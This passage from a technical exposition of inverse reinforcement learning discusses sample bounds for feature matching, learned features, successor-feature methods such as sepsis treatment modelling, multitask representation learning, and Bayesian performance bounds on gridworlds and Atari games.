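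The fast-rate analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which allows pretrained features, has the same limit. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator, their bound on the relative entropy keeps a term for the mismatch between the demonstrator and the best policy the class can produce. More recordings don't reduce this term. Their paper is purely theoretical, so they don't estimate the term for any actual network.

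### Features learned from the same recordings

If the network learns its features from other data, such as videos of other drivers, the features are fixed before the demonstrations arrive. The 2004 bound on the number of demonstrations needed, which rests on Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the k features, then still applies.

If the network learns its k features from the demonstrations themselves, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to those features. Training may favour features whose averages happen to be unusual in these recordings. Similarly, someone who tosses a thousand coins ten times each and picks the one with the most heads will overestimate from those tosses how often that coin lands heads.

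The proof then needs a bound that holds for every feature map the network could have learned. If the number of maps is finite, a union bound covers them all by replacing k in the logarithm with k times the number of maps. In an earlier example, 64 fixed features required about 1,600 recordings for a gap of 10 at a discount of 0.99. A network with 10,000 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^320,000 maps, which raises the requirement to about 44 million recordings. For infinite classes, covering numbers and Rademacher complexities replace the number of maps, and their values are as large as they are for discriminators.

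A less demanding remedy is to train the network on half of the recordings and estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from the other half. The features then don't depend on the second half, so 1,600 recordings in that half are enough. But each step uses only half the data, which is hard to accept when there are only ten recordings.

Neither remedy reduces the representation error, because the true reward may be linear in features other than the ones that training chose.

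### Learning from hospital records alone

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, learned both the features and the feature expectations from demonstrations. They wanted to study how doctors treat sepsis, where an apprentice can't practise on patients and no accurate simulator exists. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the recordings to predict both the demonstrator's action and the next state.
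2. Use its shared hidden layers as the features, and its predicted actions as the first policy.
3. Train a second network to estimate the current policy's feature expectations.
4. Find the max-margin weights, as Abbeel and Ng did, train a new policy on the resulting reward, and go back to step 3.

The second network estimates successor features, which are feature expectations counted from a given state and action onwards. They satisfy

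ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ · E[ψ(s′,a′)],

where the next state s′ comes from the recordings and the next action a′ from the policy under evaluation. This is the usual equation for Q-values with a vector of features in place of the reward, so standard deep reinforcement learning techniques can solve it.

The equation lets the method evaluate a policy that nobody has run, but only where the recordings contain the actions that policy would take. If the policy differs from the demonstrator's behaviour, the recordings do not bound ε_F, the error in computing feature expectations. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a policy close to the demonstrator's. Without this start, their method did not converge on the sepsis data.

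Those data covered 17,898 intensive-care patients, with 46 measurements per time step and five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. On held-out patients, the learned policy chose the doctors' dose level 79% of the time. Two earlier methods for the same setting reached 39% and 36% with the same features and the same first policy. But the network from step 1 reached 80% on its own, so learning a reward didn't improve the match. A similar network that did not predict the next state reached 29%.

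Agreement of 79% also guarantees little about the patients' outcomes. A recording has at most 20 steps, so no policy can lose more than 20 points. Even for a deterministic demonstrator, the classic cloning bound allows a gap of 20² × 0.21, or 84 points.

The method's contribution is the reward itself. This reward penalised withholding the drug from patients with low blood pressure, a high heart rate or few platelets, and clinical experts found these patterns sensible. Their judgement is useful evidence about the features, but it covers only the patterns that were plotted.

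### Matching features that keep changing

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) lets the apprentice practise but removes the discriminator. The method minimises the distance between the demonstrator's and the apprentice's feature expectations. As in the 2016 method of Ho, Gupta and Ermon, the reward that best separates the two has weights w proportional to μ_E − μ(π), so the adversary's best reply can be computed by subtraction instead of learned by a second network. The dot product of w with the successor features gives the Q-values for this reward, and the policy takes a small step towards actions with higher Q-values. The features depend only on the state, so the demonstrations need not include actions.

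The designer supplies no features, so the method learns them during training. Jain and colleagues tried six sources of features on ten simulated control tasks, giving the apprentice a single demonstration each time. The table shows the total reward averaged over the ten tasks, with a maximum of 1,000.

| Source of the features | What the network learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Nothing | 553 |
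| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the state | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | Infer the action between two states | 555 |
| Forward dynamics | Predict the next state | 810 |
| Temporal distance | Estimate the number of steps between two states | 534 |
| Adversarial | Separate the apprentice's states from the demonstrator's | 731 |

Every row uses the same objective, and the theorem applies equally to each set of features once they are fixed. The large differences show how much performance depends on the features, although some features may also be harder to match than others. No source of features was best on every task. Inverse-dynamics features earned 129 points and adversarial features 849 when the task was to make a four-legged robot walk, but for a two-legged walker the scores were 936 and 850. Comparing the sources required the true rewards, which a designer who relies on demonstrations doesn't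 have.

With forward-dynamics features, the method beat cloning and three adversarial methods on six of the ten tasks, and at least one adversarial method did better on the other four. It was also less sensitive to the choice of policy optimiser. A weaker optimiser lowered its average from 810 to 793, and lowered the strongest adversarial method's average from 676 to 562.

The number of recordings does not explain this success, because with one recording Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound at the 95% level, even for a single fixed feature. Only the random network is fixed in advance. The others learn mostly from the apprentice's own experience, which depends on the demonstration because the demonstration shapes the policy. Jain and colleagues say that, without privileged information, one generally can't ensure that the features can express the true reward. They suppose that features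 that distinguish many kinds of behaviour will be rich enough to do so, and they test this only through the rewards the apprentice earns.

### Learning the features from related tasks

If many related tasks share a useful set of features, demonstrations of the other tasks can help the apprentice find it. Arora, Du and colleagues (2020) proved how many tasks are enough in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*. They train one feature map on demonstrations of T tasks, with a separate linear policy for each task, then freeze the map and fit another linear policy to clone a new demonstrator.

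For a finite class Φ of maps, the average gap on a new task is at most ε plus a term for an imperfect map if, leaving out constants,

T ≥ H⁴R² log|Φ| / ε² and n ≥ H⁴R²K / ε²,

where n is the number of demonstrations per task, H the number of steps, K the number of actions and R the largest length of the feature vector. T must also be at least of order H⁴ log(1/δ)/ε² for the guarantee to fail with probability at most δ. The class of maps affects the number of tasks but not the number of demonstrations of the new one. Without the other tasks, the corresponding bound for the new task would contain log|Φ| as well.

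With 100 steps, four actions, a gap of 10, R = 1 and log|Φ| = 1,000, the new task needs four million demonstrations instead of a billion, but only after the apprentice has seen a billion other tasks with four million demonstrations each. These are upper bounds. They show that sharing can help when the map is complicated and related tasks are plentiful, but they don't establish how many tasks a real system would need.

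The proof assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that the new task comes from the same distribution, and that every demonstrator is deterministic. It also assumes that a single map in Φ suits every demonstrator, meaning that a linear policy on top of it can give that demonstrator's action a probability of at least 1−κ in every state. Because the map is imperfect, the bound includes a term of order H²κ. With κ = 0.01 and H = 100, this term is about 100, which is the largest possible loss over 100 steps.

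Arora and colleagues saw a similar limit in their experiments. On a simulated swimmer that had to reach different target speeds, a map learned from two or four demonstrators helped when the new task had few demonstrations. Using more demonstrators always helped, but when the new task had more demonstrations, learning from scratch did better because the extra data could not improve the frozen map.

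Their map is designed to represent policies, so it doesn't supply the features that a reward-matching theorem requires. A map that lets a linear policy turn left at the right moments may contain no information about why the driver turned. They also analyse learning from states without actions, which is closer to feature matching, but that analysis requires a learner that can restart a simulator from any state and discriminators that can represent each demonstrator's value function.

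### A bound for one particular policy

The theorems so far state in advance how many demonstrations will be enough. Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a bound for a given policy from the demonstrations at hand. Their features are known, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the action's best achievable value and c measures the demonstrator's reliability.
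2. Sample many reward weights, favouring those that make the recorded actions likely.
3. For each sampled reward, compute how far the policy falls short of the best possible one.
4. Sort these shortfalls and report one just above the 95th percentile. With 1,000 samples, it is the 961st smallest, which allows for sampling error.

On 200 random gridworlds with one demonstration each, the bound was on average 0.94 above the true loss and held in 98% of the worlds. A bound derived from Syed and Schapire's count of the demonstrations needed was 142.59 above the true loss. Since no loss in these worlds can exceed 10, that bound guaranteed nothing, and it would have taken 23,146 demonstrations to make it as tight as the first.

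The improvement comes from ignoring unlikely rewards. A second experiment compared the method with a worst-case bound equal to the largest mismatch in any one feature. The single demonstration showed a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
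| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy's lane choices differ most from the demonstrator's. A reward that depended only on lanes would justify that ranking, but it wouldn't explain why the demonstrator kept steering around cars.

The bound depends on the assumed reliability, c. When demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at c = 50 the bound was often below the true loss. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a given demonstrator to future work.

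### Ranked Atari games

This method solves a decision process for every reward it samples, which for an Atari game would take more than ten hours per sample. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* avoids this with Bayesian REX, a method that uses ranked demonstrations and a frozen network. The probability that run j ranks above run i is

exp(w·Φ_j) / (exp(w·Φ_i) + exp(w·Φ_j)),

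where Φ_i is the sum of the features over run i. The network has 64 output features, so a whole run reduces to 64 stored numbers, and a laptop can sample 100,000 rewards in about five minutes. Evaluating a policy under all of them takes one estimate of its feature expectations and one matrix multiplication. This speed depends entirely on the reward being linear in frozen features.

The network learns from the same demonstrations that later determine the weights. Because it could overfit to a few rankings, it also learns to predict actions, next states and elapsed time, and to reconstruct the image. With 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, the policy averaged 391 points, while the best demonstration scored 32.

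The researchers then calculated bounds for several policies, including one that did nothing. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of each policy's value over the sampled rewards.

| Game | Policy | True score | Mean estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest trained | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | Strongest trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
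| Breakout | Weakest trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

The estimates can only rank policies. They are not in game points, because the method fixes the length of the weight vector. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, doing nothing had the best mean estimate because the run lasted almost 100,000 steps and many of the sampled reward functions gave a small reward for each step. The lower bound revealed that this was a poor policy.

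In Breakout, the lower bound wrongly ranked doing nothing above the weakest trained policy and ranked the best policy last, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper bricks. Ranking one run of the best policy above the demonstrations and one run of doing nothing below them corrected both errors. The lower bounds became 289.1 for the best policy and −13.5 for doing nothing.

### What the bound misses if a feature is missing

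The sampled rewards differ only in their weights. If the 64 features omit cyclists, none of the 100,000 rewards accounts for them, the 5th percentile doesn't include the risk of hitting one, and sampling more rewards doesn't help. The reported uncertainty covers the feature weights but not the choice of features. The paper assumes the features are trained well and leaves detecting a missing feature to future work.

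Unlike unranked demonstrations, rankings contain information about the reward, so they can warn of a missing feature. If people consistently prefer one of two runs with the same 64 feature totals, every choice of weights still gives that preference a probability of one half. Poor predictions on held-out rankings would therefore suggest a missing feature, although careless ranking could also cause them. The test works only if the ranked runs differ in the missing feature, so twelve drives on roads without cyclists would not reveal that a feature for cyclists was missing.
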